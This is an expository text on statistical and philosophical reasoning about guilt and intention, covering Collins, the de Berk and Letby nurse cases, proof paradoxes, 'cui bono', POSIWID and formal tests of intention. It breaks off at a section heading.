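The Supreme Court of California, in *People v. Collins* (1968), reversed Malcolm's conviction. (Janet hadn't appealed.) The prosecutor had no evidence for any of the six numbers, and the instructor had admitted that he couldn't put a probability on a car being yellow. No one had shown that the features were independent, either. For example, most men with beards also have moustaches. If all of them do, the 1 in 4 for a moustache shouldn't be multiplied in, and the result becomes 1 in 3 million with the other numbers unchanged.

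The court's deeper objection would apply even if the 1 in 12 million were correct. That number is the chance that a couple picked at random would fit the description, and the jury needed to know whether this couple was the guilty one. Suppose that 12 million couples could have been in the area. We should then expect one of them to match on average, and the Poisson formula from the authorship example gives a probability of 0.368 that none does, 0.368 that exactly one does, and 0.264 that more than one does. But the witnesses saw a matching couple, so we can rule out "none". The probability that there is at least one more is therefore 0.264 divided by 0.632, or about 42%. (The court put it at approximately 41%.)

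Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. If each of 12 million couples was equally likely to be guilty at first, a match that multiplies the Collinses' odds of guilt by 12 million makes those odds only about even.

Even odds are nowhere near proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but the prosecution had other evidence. Brooks's purse had held between $35 and $40, and Malcolm paid $35 in traffic fines the next day. He told the police he had won the money gambling, but Janet said it came from her wages. When officers came to arrest the couple, Malcolm ran out of the back door and hid in a neighbour's closet. These facts have little to do with how the couple looked or what they drove, so they could have added real weight to the description. The court thought the case was close enough that the jury might well have decided differently without the mathematics.

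### How many innocent nurses would fit?

The Collins prosecutor treated the chance that an innocent couple would match the description as the chance that this couple was innocent, a mistake called the prosecutor's fallacy. This mistake is particularly tempting when the evidence is a series of deaths.

Suppose a nurse has been on duty for so many deaths that the chance of this happening to an innocent nurse is 1 in 10,000. In a country with 300,000 innocent nurses, about 30 will have a run like this through bad luck. If there is also one nurse who murders patients, and she shows the same pattern, then about 31 nurses show it and one of them is a killer. Based on the pattern alone, any nurse who shows it is about 3% likely to be the killer, whereas someone who commits the fallacy would conclude that she is 99.99% likely to be.

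In the odds form, prior odds of 1 to 300,000 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 10,000 give posterior odds of 1 to 30. A hospital would be reckless to ignore odds like these, so the pattern is a good reason to investigate, but it is far too weak to justify a conviction. To reach a 95% probability of guilt, or odds of 19 to 1, the other evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 570. A reliable test for poison might provide that, but an odd personality wouldn't.

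The example also favours the prosecution, because it assumes that there is a killer. In most murder trials, everyone agrees that somebody killed the victim. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, points out that when patients die in hospital, investigators may have to decide whether anyone killed them, as well as who did. In such cases, the hypothesis that investigators are most likely to leave out is that nobody did it.

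### The conviction and acquittal of Lucia de Berk

That hypothesis proved correct for Lucia de Berk, a Dutch paediatric nurse. According to *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, gossip about her troubled childhood and striking personality had put her under suspicion at her hospital for some months. Investigators then linked her to more deaths at two other hospitals where she had worked. Toxicology tests weakly supported the claim that she had poisoned two of the patients. Her diary mentioned a "compulsion" on a day when a patient had died, which looked sinister to people who already suspected her. In 2003, a court convicted her of four murders and three attempted murders. After an appeal in 2004, the number of murders rose to seven.

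At the first trial, a criminologist testified that the probability of so many deaths occurring on her shifts by chance was 1 in 342 million. He got this figure by calculating a p-value for each of the three hospitals and multiplying them. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work.

Multiplying p-values is an elementary mistake, because the product gets smaller with every hospital even if nothing unusual happens at any of them. Take a nurse who has worked at 20 hospitals with a perfectly ordinary p-value of 0.5 at each. The product is less than one in a million, so on this method she would be in serious trouble merely for changing jobs. The standard correction, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, asks how often three innocent p-values would have a product as small as $q$. The answer is

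$$q\left(1 + L + \tfrac{1}{2}L^2\right), \quad \text{where } L = \ln(1/q)$$

For 1 in 342 million, this gives roughly 1 in 1.6 million. That is still tiny, so the multiplication was not the main problem.

A bigger problem was that the model assumed incidents fell at random across the shifts, so that innocent nurses could differ only by luck. But real nurses work different hours and look after different patients. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, allowed for innocent differences between nurses and recalculated the probability from the same data. They found that an innocent nurse's chance of experiencing the 14 incidents that led to de Berk's conviction was about 1 in 49. That figure depends on how much one assumes that nurses vary, so it isn't definitive. But no court should rely on a probability that becomes nearly seven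 million times larger after a reasonable change of assumption.

Neither calculation accounted for how the incidents on the list were chosen. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) reports that several medical experts classified certain incidents as inexplicable, and therefore suspicious, explicitly because de Berk had been there. This makes the argument circular. A ward might have 20 collapses, ten on a nurse's shifts and ten on other people's. If reviewers who suspect her classify eight of her ten as suspicious but only two of the others, then 80% of the suspicious incidents happened on her shifts, compared with half of all the collapses. No statistical test applied to the final list can detect this bias.

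When the statistics became controversial, the court claimed to have dropped the calculations from its verdict. According to Gill and colleagues, the court still relied on an intuitive sense that the coincidence was "very improbable". Relying on intuition may be worse than using a bad number, because an expert can at least check a number.

The case against de Berk failed after new medical evidence undermined the toxicology in the incident that had started the investigation. A court retried the case in 2010 and acquitted her. Gill (2014), in *Rarity of Respiratory Arrest in ED?*, says the judges found that doctors' mistakes had shortened patients' lives and that nurses had fought to save those patients. Gill took part in the effort to clear de Berk's name and contributed to much of the English-language writing on the case, so his account is not neutral, but the acquittal is a matter of record.

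The Royal Statistical Society's guidance follows largely from mistakes like these. Green and colleagues want investigators to consider whether the deaths could plausibly have had causes other than murder. *RSS publishes report on dealing with uncertainty in medical "murder" cases* adds that suspicion often starts with a surprising cluster of deaths, and that the Society has major concerns about how people analyse and interpret such clusters. It also says that expert witnesses should have the appropriate qualifications. In practice, this means collecting every death and collapse in the period and having doctors classify them without knowing who was on duty, before anyone looks at the rota. Investigators also need to check what else changed on the ward, because sicker patients or fewer staff could produce a cluster without any crime.

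### Where the Lucy Letby case stands

Lucy Letby was a nurse on the neonatal unit of the Countess of Chester Hospital in England, where deaths and sudden collapses of babies rose significantly between June 2015 and June 2016. In August 2023, a jury convicted her of seven murders and seven counts of attempted murder. It acquitted her on two other counts of attempted murder and couldn't reach a verdict on six more. A second jury convicted her of one of those six in 2024. She is serving 15 whole-life terms and maintains her innocence.

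In *Lucy Letby v R* (2024), the Court of Appeal refused the nurse Lucy Letby permission to appeal against her first set of convictions and described the case as circumstantial. The prosecution said she was the only person on the unit at all of the deaths and collapses. The police found more than 200 confidential handover sheets under her bed, and a handwritten note that ended "I am evil, I did this." She had also searched for some of the bereaved families on Facebook. Letby testified that she had taken the sheets home by accident, that only 21 concerned babies in the case, and that she searched for people on Facebook all the time. Evidence like this is hard to weigh because nobody knows how many innocent nurses take papers home or look up patients' families.

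Most of the trial, however, was about medical evidence. Prosecution experts testified that Letby had injected air into some babies' veins, forced air or milk into the stomachs of others, and poisoned two with insulin. If these experts were wrong about how the babies came to harm, the note and the handover sheets don't connect her to any crime. Most of the published criticism is therefore about whether any babies were murdered.

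Some of the criticism concerns the list of incidents. According to The Justice Gap, the statistician John O'Quigley said the prosecution's shift chart showed only that when Letby was on duty, she was on duty. Phil Hammond, a doctor who writes for the magazine Private Eye, reported at least 35 deaths or collapses that should have been in the chart for it to be statistically sound, and ten deaths when Letby wasn't on duty. This is the same objection as in the de Berk case, and its strength depends on whether the people who selected the incidents knew who had been working. The main reply is that the convictions didn't rest on the chart, since doctors gave evidence on each baby separately. The verdicts give this reply some support, because the first jury didn't convict Letby on eight of the 22 counts even though the prosecution placed her at every incident.

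The air embolisms, or bubbles of air in the bloodstream, are also in dispute. Prosecution experts drew on a 1989 paper that described skin discolouration in babies with this condition. Its co-author, the neonatologist Shoo Lee, told the Court of Appeal that none of the babies in the trial should have received that diagnosis, and that doctors shouldn't make it merely by excluding other causes. The judges refused to admit his evidence, partly because they thought the defence should have presented it at the trial, the NZ Herald reports. That reason is procedural and doesn't settle the medical question. The defence had instructed its own experts, but the only witnesses it called were Letby and a plumber.

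The insulin evidence looked stronger. Blood tests on two babies, eight months apart, appeared to show insulin that their bodies hadn't made. Letby accepted at trial that someone had poisoned both babies but denied doing it. The judge told the jury that if they were sure of two deliberate poisonings, they should consider whether two different people could have acted independently. That reasoning is sound if there were two poisonings, because two poisoners on one small unit would be an extraordinary coincidence. The tests compared insulin with C-peptide, a substance that the body releases along with its own insulin. Private Eye, which has campaigned on the case, cites an April 2026 paper which found that premature babies can have very high ratios of insulin to C-peptide without being given insulin. The two researchers who wrote it have been helping with Letby's application. Her concession at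 trial isn't evidence against their finding, because if she is innocent, she could have known about the insulin only from the same tests.

Peter Hindmarsh, a professor who specialises in children's hormones, interpreted those tests for the prosecution. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that his hospital trust had barred him from treating patients in March 2023, during the trial, and that the jury never knew. According to *UK expert in Letby case barred from clinical practice*, a UA.News article relaying the Guardian's report, the defence knew that the medical regulator was investigating him but not that the trust had barred him. Hindmarsh did not respond to the Guardian's questions. The defence could have used the trust's decision to challenge him in front of the jury, though the decision doesn't show that his conclusions about the two babies were wrong.

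The convictions still stand. A court also refused Letby permission to appeal against the retrial verdict, according to RTHK's *Jailed British nurse Lucy Letby loses appeal* (2024). Her remaining route is the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which can send a case back to the appeal court if there is a "real possibility" that the court would not uphold the conviction. The CCRC received a preliminary application in February 2025 and further material up to January 2026, according to its *Chair's statement on Lucy Letby application review*. By then her barrister had submitted 31 reports by 26 experts, according to The Independent's *No further criminal charges to be brought against killer nurse Lucy Letby*. A panel of doctors supporting her blames poor care and natural causes. Her lawyers have asked the CCRC for an urgent review because of the Hindmarsh disclosures, IBTimes UK reported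 on 20 November 2026 in *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns*. The CCRC had not yet announced a decision at that time.

Two other developments in 2026 bear less on Letby's guilt than the headlines might suggest. In January, prosecutors decided not to charge her over nine more babies because the evidence didn't meet their test, although the police thought it did. Later that year, an independent prosecutor upheld the decision for six of those babies, according to Henrys's *CPS decision not to charge Lucy Letby over six more babies upheld*. In September, a public inquiry found a "complete failure" to protect babies at the hospital, according to CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented*. The prosecutors were considering different allegations, and the inquiry took the convictions as its starting point.

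### When the probability is right but seems insufficient

In all these cases, people disputed the probabilities or the facts behind them. But even when everyone accepts the probability, a verdict based on it can seem wrong. Philosophers call such examples proof paradoxes.

Civil courts in most common-law countries decide for the side whose claim is more likely than not. In *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, Blome-Tillmann describes a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 300 have paid. The organisers, who issued no tickets, pick John at random from the crowd and sue him. The probability that he didn't pay is 70%, well above the threshold, yet courts consistently reject such claims, and most people agree with them. If the organisers could win against John, they could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 300 who paid.

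If a police officer saw John climb the fence, and eyewitnesses were reliable enough to make the probability of his guilt 70% again, the organisers would win. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, use a similar example about a bus that injures someone. A witness who is right 70% of the time can establish that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, but the fact that the company runs 70% of the buses in town can't. Probability can't explain the difference, because it is 70% in both cases.

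*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) offers one explanation, based on causes, using the example of an accident in a town where Red Cab operates 60% of the taxis. Thomson assumes that when a court holds someone responsible, it shouldn't be mere luck if the verdict is correct, so the court needs evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. A witness's report normally has one, because the cab's color causes the witness to say "red". Red Cab's market share has no such connection, and would have been the same whichever cab was involved. On this view, the court may rely on the witness but not on the market share.

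But the causal connection exists only if the witness is right. If she mistook an orange cab for a red one in bad light, no red cab caused her report. The court can't check for the connection separately, so if the witness is 70% reliable, the chance that the connection exists is only about 70%. It's not obvious why that is better than a 70% chance that the defendant did it.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher avoid this problem by asking what the court would have believed if the facts had been different. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

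1. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false.
2. Knowledge requires sensitivity.
3. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness probably wouldn't have said it was a Blue Bus, so a court that relies on her has a sensitive belief.
4. If the bus had belonged to another company, the Blue Bus Company would still run 70% of the buses, and a court that relied on this would still blame it. Its belief is not sensitive, so it isn't knowledge.

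Michael Pardo, a legal scholar, objects that the relevant property is safety rather than sensitivity. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, regardless of what the court would have believed if it had been. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre defend their account of statistical evidence against him and question the value of safety.

A more serious difficulty is explaining why a court shouldn't blame someone when it doesn't know they are responsible. A person hit by a bus wants the right company to pay, and may not care whether the judge's belief is knowledge. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper by the same three philosophers, calls an attachment to knowledge for its own sake "knowledge-fetishism". They had already insisted in 2012 that explaining the intuition about statistics doesn't justify it.

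Their own reason for hesitating over statistical evidence concerns incentives. If John will lose in court whether or not he pays, he has no legal reason to pay. Similarly, if the Blue Bus Company is liable for every unidentified bus, its smaller rivals can drive carelessly without being held liable, provided nobody sees which company's bus it was. This seems to be the best argument against relying on market shares, and it doesn't depend on any particular account of knowledge.

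The philosopher Martin Smith offers a third account. He says that evidence gives normic support to a claim if it would take more explanation for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true. If the officer says she saw John climb the fence but he didn't, something must have gone wrong. Perhaps she lied, or saw someone who looked like him. If 70% of the crowd broke in and John paid, nothing has gone wrong, because somebody had to be among the 300 who paid. Smith would therefore require normic support as well as a probability above 50%. The officer's testimony meets both conditions, but the headcount meets only the second.

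Blome-Tillmann replies with a counterexample. At a bullfight, again only 300 of the 1,000 spectators have paid, and anonymous activists have left flyers claiming responsibility for the gatecrashing. The organisers sue Luis, a 22-year-old political science student. Surveys show that 86% of people in their early twenties disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83% of people with a background in the social sciences or humanities. If Luis bought a ticket, we'd want to know why, whereas joining the protest would explain his presence. The evidence, though entirely statistical, therefore gives normic support to the claim that he broke in, yet holding him liable still seems wrong. A defender of Smith could answer that a student who likes bullfighting needs little explanation, since the same surveys imply there are plenty of them. But then the theory needs a more precise account of when something requires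 explanation, which Smith leaves largely to intuition.

Perhaps the intuition is mistaken. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that considerations about knowledge, rather than accuracy, don't show that statistical evidence is insufficient for legal responsibility. The arithmetic of the gatecrasher case makes this view hard to dismiss. If the organisers sue everyone, the court makes 300 mistakes by always ruling for them and 700 by always ruling against them. A court that rejects the headcount but accepts witnesses who are 70% reliable therefore makes 400 extra mistakes to avoid an error rate that it accepts from witnesses. There may still be a practical reason to reject the headcount. Organisers who bring no other evidence might not have looked for anything better, and rejecting their claim encourages future plaintiffs to look.

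The argument from accuracy is much less persuasive in criminal law, where convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 spectators had broken in and that the penalty was prison. Convicting everyone would be correct 99% of the time, which is probably more often than many eyewitnesses are. But it would certainly imprison ten people who had paid, and they could have protected themselves only by staying at home.

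## From the result to the intention

An observer who knows only the result of an act can still reason backwards from it by assuming that somebody intended the result and asking who benefits. This method suggests both a culprit and a motive in one step, so its assumptions are worth checking.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel published online in instalments between 2010 and 2015, Lucius Malfoy teaches his son the rule as a way to make sense of a strange plot. Readers soon applied it to the novel itself. In *Who Set Up Hermione?*, elharo used it to work out who had framed Hermione for attempted murder. He listed the consequences, which included Harry losing his fortune and falling out with several powerful allies, and asked who gained from the broken alliances. He concluded that it was the Defence Professor, which later chapters confirmed.

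### The rule as an argument

Written out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody wanted the result.
2. That person had enough control over events to bring it about.
3. Few other people wanted it.
4. So one of the few who stood to benefit probably brought it about.

A novel suits this argument unusually well, because the author really did intend everything that happens in it. Outside fiction, each premise can fail.

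The question "who benefits?" is much older than the novel. In 80 BCE, the 26-year-old Cicero defended Sextus Roscius, who was accused of murdering his father on a street in Rome. The speech is Cicero's earliest surviving criminal defence, according to the University of Vermont's *Cicero Pro Roscio Amerino*. Cicero told the court that Lucius Cassius, a judge famous for his severity, used to ask of every case *cui bono*, "to whose benefit?" Cicero's reason for the question, according to Sententiae Antiquae's *Clodius The Monster and the Origin of "Cui Bono"*, was that nobody commits a crime without hoping to profit. In *Pro S. Roscio Amerino* (translation published in 1903), he then turned the question on the men who now held the dead man's wealth. One of them, Titus Roscius, was sitting in court on the prosecution's side.

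Cassius's question is more modest than Yudkowsky's rule. Cassius asked it at trials, and in this trial nobody doubted that someone had committed murder. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the observer also assumes that the result was intended. In the case of Lucia de Berk, the court had to establish whether the result was intended, and it got this wrong.

Cicero's own story also shows that the person who benefits most from a crime may not have committed it. Chrysogonus, a freedman of the dictator Sulla, gained the most from the murder, buying an estate worth six million sesterces for two thousand. But Cicero says that Chrysogonus heard about the murder only four days later, in Sulla's camp. On this account he was an opportunist and not the killer, though someone who quickly exploits a death looks much like someone who planned it.

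### Accidents, failed plans and crowds of beneficiaries

We can't assume that somebody wanted the result, because it may have been an accident. Accidents have beneficiaries too, since almost anything that happens is good for someone. Suppose a warehouse burns down, and its owner had insured it for more than it was worth. How much should that make us suspect the owner of setting the fire?

Suppose, for illustration, that owners deliberately start 50 of every 1,000 warehouse fires, always for the insurance money. Suppose also that one in ten of the other 950 owners would happen to profit from a fire. Then 145 owners profit, of whom 50 are arsonists, so learning that an owner profited raises the probability of arson from 5% to about 34%. That is more than enough to justify an investigation, but about two out of three owners who profit are innocent. If half of the innocent owners would profit,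 perhaps because property prices have collapsed, the probability is under 10%.

So benefit is evidence like any other, and it is weaker the more innocent people benefit. When many people benefit, it becomes class evidence. A fall in a company's share price helps its competitors, everyone who bet against the shares and everyone who hoped to buy them cheaply, and nothing about the fall distinguishes between them. People may also benefit from something they did not want. If a daughter inherits her mother's house, it would be wrong to infer from the inheritance alone that she wanted her mother to die.

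Failed plans cause a different problem, because the result is not what anybody intended. Cicero faced this in a later case. In 52 BCE, the politician Clodius died in a fight on the Appian Way with the followers of his enemy Milo. Judging by the result, Milo was the obvious suspect. Cicero, defending Milo, again quoted Cassius, but he asked who would have benefited if *Milo* had died. Clodius would have, so Cicero argued that Clodius had planned an ambush and lost the fight.

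This is legitimate in principle, since ambushes do fail. But an observer who may choose which unrealised plan to ask about can incriminate almost anyone, including the victim. The court convicted Milo. Asconius, who wrote a commentary on the speech about a century later, thought both sides were wrong about the ambush. In his account, the two parties met by chance, and Milo decided to have the wounded Clodius killed only after the fight had begun. If he was right, Milo intended the death even though nobody had planned the meeting that made it possible.

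elharo allowed himself some of the same freedom. He conceded that the plot against Hermione might not have gone entirely to plan, and picked out the consequences that he thought were still intentional. He also counted the Defence Professor's implausible story as evidence against him, then noticed that a clever enough plotter might have told a bad story on purpose. An observer who would have found a good story equally suspicious learns nothing from either.

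### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

People apply similar reasoning to hospitals, governments and police forces, where there may be no single plotter. Their slogan is "the purpose of a system is what it does", often shortened to POSIWID. It comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. He used it in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise* and in many later talks, one of which he published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002).

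Beer's examples were partly jokes. His car broke down, and the manufacturer moved spare parts between garages so slowly that other things broke before the first part arrived. The company may have been trying to avoid tying up money in spare parts, but as far as Beer was concerned, it ran a system for not supplying them. He also concluded that the purpose of the railway near his home in Wales was to discourage him from travelling by rail. He took these examples to show that an observer imputes a purpose to a system, which is a much weaker claim than that someone at the railway company wanted to discourage him.

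The slogan now has at least two meanings, which nelhage (2025) distinguishes. The first is advice to engineers that, to understand a complicated system, they should find out how its parts actually behave and ignore how they are supposed to. If software is meant to log every message, for example, they should check whether it does. This advice is almost a truism, and it involves no claim about anybody's mind. The second meaning is that if a system persistently does harm, its designers or operators may well want it to, whatever they claim. nelhage considers this a useful heuristic that is easy to overuse.

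Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting from a strong version, that the outputs of a system are "precisely what it was designed to do". The blogger Scott Alexander attacked this way of thinking in April 2025. If the slogan were true, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of the New York bus system would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital is trying to cure everyone and often failing, and the emissions are a side effect of transporting people. The absurdity is clearest in war, where the slogan implies that the defeated army's purpose was to lose.

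In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, Aashish Reddy replies that Alexander chose cases where the world is simply difficult. Reddy defends the slogan for cases where the result comes from an organisation's own incentives and could be changed by restructuring it. A civil service may describe its goal as rapid innovation, but if it rewards caution and slowness, its purpose is better described by what it does. Reddy distinguishes goals, which belong to individuals with minds, from purposes, which belong to systems. An institution's founders, current leaders and staff may all have different goals, and he sees no good way to pick one set as the purpose of the whole.

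Alexander thinks "purpose" and "goal" are synonyms. He would say that the civil service aims at change and that perverse incentives prevent it. So far the dispute is about a word, since both men agree on what the civil service does and why.

A more useful question is when a persistent result is evidence that somebody wants it. The likelihood ratio gives a fairly good answer. Many cancer patients would die whether or not the hospital cared about them, so the deaths are almost no evidence of what the hospital wants. But suppose a company's "cancel my subscription" button has been broken for two years, although its engineers repair the payment page within an hour. This is much more likely if the company wants to keep unwilling customers than if it wants the button to work. Reddy's distinction between hard problems and bad incentives matters for the same reason.

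How a system responds when the result changes is even better evidence of its purpose. Alexander, in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, imagines someone warning a hospital that its cure rate is about to rise to 70%, and proposing to bring it back to 66% by getting a good doctor to start drinking again. The hospital would fire this person, which is what we'd expect if its goal were to cure as many patients as possible, but not if its goal were to cure 66%. Similarly, Reddy says we know a thermostat is for keeping a room at a set temperature because it corrects any departure from that temperature. A thermostat set to 20 degrees acts against both 18 and 22, whereas the hospital acts only against a fall in its cure rate.

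Several of Alexander's commenters argued that organisations come to depend on the problems they are supposed to solve. A homelessness charity, for example, would have to close if homelessness ended, so its staff have an interest in prolonging it. Alexander answers by asking whether there would be fewer fires if a city abolished its fire department. There obviously wouldn't, so such organisations don't always do more harm than good, but the incentive could still affect what they do. A fire department could prevent thousands of fires and still resist a cheap sprinkler law that would halve its budget. We could find out by looking at what it lobbied for.

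The mistake is often to treat several organisations as one. Some groups in San Francisco try to build shelters for homeless people, while others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. According to Alexander, each group does what it says it does, but together they prolong the problem. Anyone who infers the purpose of the combined "system" from that result will attribute to it an intention that nobody in the city has.

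When a result fits several intentions, outside evidence can also settle which one was behind it. When the Biden administration banned exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, the ban gave China a reason to make its own. Judging by effects alone, we would have to take seriously the possibility that this was the aim. Hardly anybody takes it seriously, because they also know what officials said, who lobbied them and what people in foreign policy were worried about.

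### Malice, carelessness and the prior odds

A popular rule, Hanlon's razor, points in the opposite direction: never attribute to malice what stupidity can adequately explain. It is named after Robert Hanlon, who contributed it to a 1980 collection of jokes about Murphy's law. The rule is best understood as a claim about prior odds. If stupidity adequately explains a result, a fool would be about as likely as a villain to produce it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The conclusion then depends on the prior odds, which favor stupidity because fools are far more common than villains.

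The advice is usually sound for a single event. Suppose that among a shop's cashiers who give the wrong change, 50 are careless for every one who cheats. Careless mistakes favour the shop half the time, and cheating always does. A customer who gets too little change should therefore double the odds of cheating from 1:50 to 1:25, or a probability of about 4%. The customer can reasonably complain about the mistake, but that probability is too low to justify calling the cashier a thief.

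Suppose the same cashier makes eight mistakes and all of them favour the shop. A careless cashier would have about a 1 in 256 chance of this, so the odds of cheating become 256 to 50, a probability of about 84%. Someone who applied the razor to each mistake separately would excuse all eight, and this is probably the most common way people go wrong with it.

However, the calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. If someone entered one wrong price into the till, all eight come from a single error, and the probability is the same as for one mistake. The calculation also assumes that customers report mistakes in both directions, but they may not report receiving too much.

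The razor is also less reliable when people know that others use it. Someone who wants to obstruct a project can lose documents, pretend to misunderstand instructions and arrive late to meetings, because colleagues will assume they are incompetent. The prior odds of malice may also be very different in a particular setting. Most people who send strange emails are harmless, but most emails that ask a company's accountant to change a supplier's bank details at short notice may be malicious.

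Finally, malice and stupidity aren't the only possible explanations. The company's managers may know that the "cancel" button is broken, understand what it does to customers, and have no particular wish to trap anyone, but never get round to a repair that would cost them money. One commenter on Alexander's post, defending Beer, said that to continue with a system whose outcomes you know is to accept those outcomes as its real purpose. He mentioned a joke about a man whose outdoor cats kept being eaten by coyotes. Each time, the man got another cat from the shelter, so he was in effect feeding shelter cats to coyotes. The joke works because he ought to have stopped. But he got the cats because he wanted a cat, so he accepted a result that he didn't intend.

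### Intending a result and merely foreseeing it

An intention is what an agent acts in order to bring about, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A side effect is a result that the agent causes, and may foresee with certainty, but doesn't act in order to bring about. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe connected intention to the question "Why?" when it asks for the agent's reason and not just for a cause. Her *Intention* (1957) describes a man pumping water into the tank of a house. Somebody has poisoned the water, and the people in the house will die. Asked why, the man says that he is moving his arm to work the pump, and working the pump to fill the tank. If he also says that he is filling the tank to kill the people inside, he is poisoning them intentionally.

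But the man may have nothing to do with the plot. Perhaps he has found out about the poison but keeps pumping because it's his job and he wants his pay. Anscombe concluded that he then knowingly supplies poisoned water but doesn't do so intentionally. She didn't mean this as an excuse, since a person can be very much to blame for something he merely foresaw. She also rejected the idea that people can choose their intentions by telling themselves something like "I only mean to be earning my wages". Whether he poisons the household intentionally depends on whether the poisoning plays any part in his reasons for pumping. If the plotters had hired him to do it, he couldn't truthfully leave it out.

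The doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic moral theology about acts that have both a good effect and a bad one, relies heavily on this distinction. According to a commenter whom Alexander quotes, the act itself must be good or at least neutral, the agent must not intend the bad effect as an end or as a means, and the good must outweigh the bad in circumstances serious enough to justify it. The agent must also take due care to limit the harm.

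Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine of double effect with two bomber pilots. The tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill civilians who live beside it. The terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to demoralize the survivors and make their government surrender. Both pilots expect the deaths and regret them. According to the doctrine, the terror bomber's act is always wrong because the deaths are his means, while the tactical bomber's may be permissible. People who reject the doctrine reply that the same number of civilians die in both cases. The two sides disagree about permissibility, but they can agree about what each pilot intended.

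### Taking the effect away

An observer can test whether an agent intended an effect by asking whether the agent would have acted the same way without that effect. If all the civilians had been in shelters, the tactical bomber would still have flown, but the terror bomber would have had no reason to. The same commenter proposed a version for organisations, which asks whether the system would happily switch to a method that produced the good result without the bad one. Alexander liked this but wondered what it means for a system to switch. If a charity could help the poor equally well without paying its chief executive, the board and donors might agree at once while the chief executive refused. The test may therefore have no single answer for an organisation with divided control.

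Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), make the test precise, with one important change. They imagine that the effect is guaranteed instead of absent, and ask whether the agent would still have a reason to act. Suppose the agent does $a$, which produces the value $x_a$ of some effect $X$. Write $EU$ for expected utility, the average value of an action to the agent over the ways things might turn out. In simplified form, the agent acted in order to affect $X$ if

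$$EU(a) \le \max_{a'} EU(a' \text{ with } X \text{ fixed at } x_a)$$

where $a'$ ranges over the alternatives. In other words, if the effect were going to happen anyway, some alternative would be at least as good. (The inequality must not already hold without fixing anything, or the agent had no reason to do $a$ in the first place.)

For example, suppose each of the two pilots values the military success he hopes for at 100, the civilian deaths at −20, and the danger of the flight at −10.

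| What happens | Value to the tactical bomber | Value to the terror bomber |
|---|---|---|
| He bombs | 70 | 70 |
| He stays at home | 0 | 0 |
| He stays at home, but the civilians die anyway | −20 | 80 |
| He bombs, but no civilians die | 90 | −10 |

If the deaths are guaranteed, the terror bomber would rather stay at home (80) than fly (70), because the deaths will bring about the surrender without him. He therefore intends the deaths, even though he dislikes them. The tactical bomber would still fly, because the factory would otherwise still be standing, so for him the deaths are a side effect. The simpler test in the last row gives the same answers, because only the terror bomber loses his reason to fly when nobody will die.

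The simpler test fails when an agent has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose Tom throws out Priya's lunchbox partly to free the shelf and partly to annoy her. Each result is worth 5 to him, and the effort is worth −1. Without either one of the results, he would still throw it out for a net gain of 4. By this test he intended neither result, which is absurd because he acted for both.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's full definition handles this by letting the observer fix several effects together, as long as the set is no larger than necessary. If only the annoyance is guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 5, which is less than the 9 Tom gets by acting. If both results are guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 10 and he has no reason to act, so he intended both.

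Fixing the effect can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the civilians in the tactical bomber's case are the factory's workers, and the factory would stop without them. He plans to destroy the machines, and regrets that people will be near them. But if the workers' deaths were guaranteed, the factory would stop and he could stay at home, so the inequality holds and he counts as intending the deaths. That seems wrong, because their deaths could have replaced his plan but weren't part of it. Taking the deaths away gives the right answer here, since he would have flown just as readily to bomb an empty factory.

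The philosopher Jonathan Bennett noticed that the terror bomber could try to exploit the simpler test. The bomber might say that he needs the civilians only to look dead until the war is over, and that he would still drop the bombs if they put people into a convincing coma instead of killing them. Strictly, then, he would act the same way without the deaths. Most people find this excuse ridiculous, because killing the civilians is how he makes them look dead. The excuse fails under the version of the test that guarantees the effect, because if the civilians were going to die anyway, they would look dead and he wouldn't need to bomb them.

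*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) extends the definition from single actions to policies, which specify what an agent does in each situation it might face. It also uses the definition to infer trained systems' intentions from their behaviour. This approach leads to the experiments, covered later, that vary an AI system's situation.

Both tests require the observer to know what the agent would have done in other circumstances, which a single act can't show. The table could list each pilot's values only because we invented the pilots. In practice, the closest substitute is a record of what the agent did on other occasions. If Tom throws out every unlabelled container each Friday, including his friends', he would probably have thrown out Priya's without the argument. If hers is the first he has ever thrown out, it is much harder to believe that he was following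 a routine. Choosing a goal that makes sense of the whole pattern of behaviour is called inverse planning, which the next section explains.

### How people misjudge intentions

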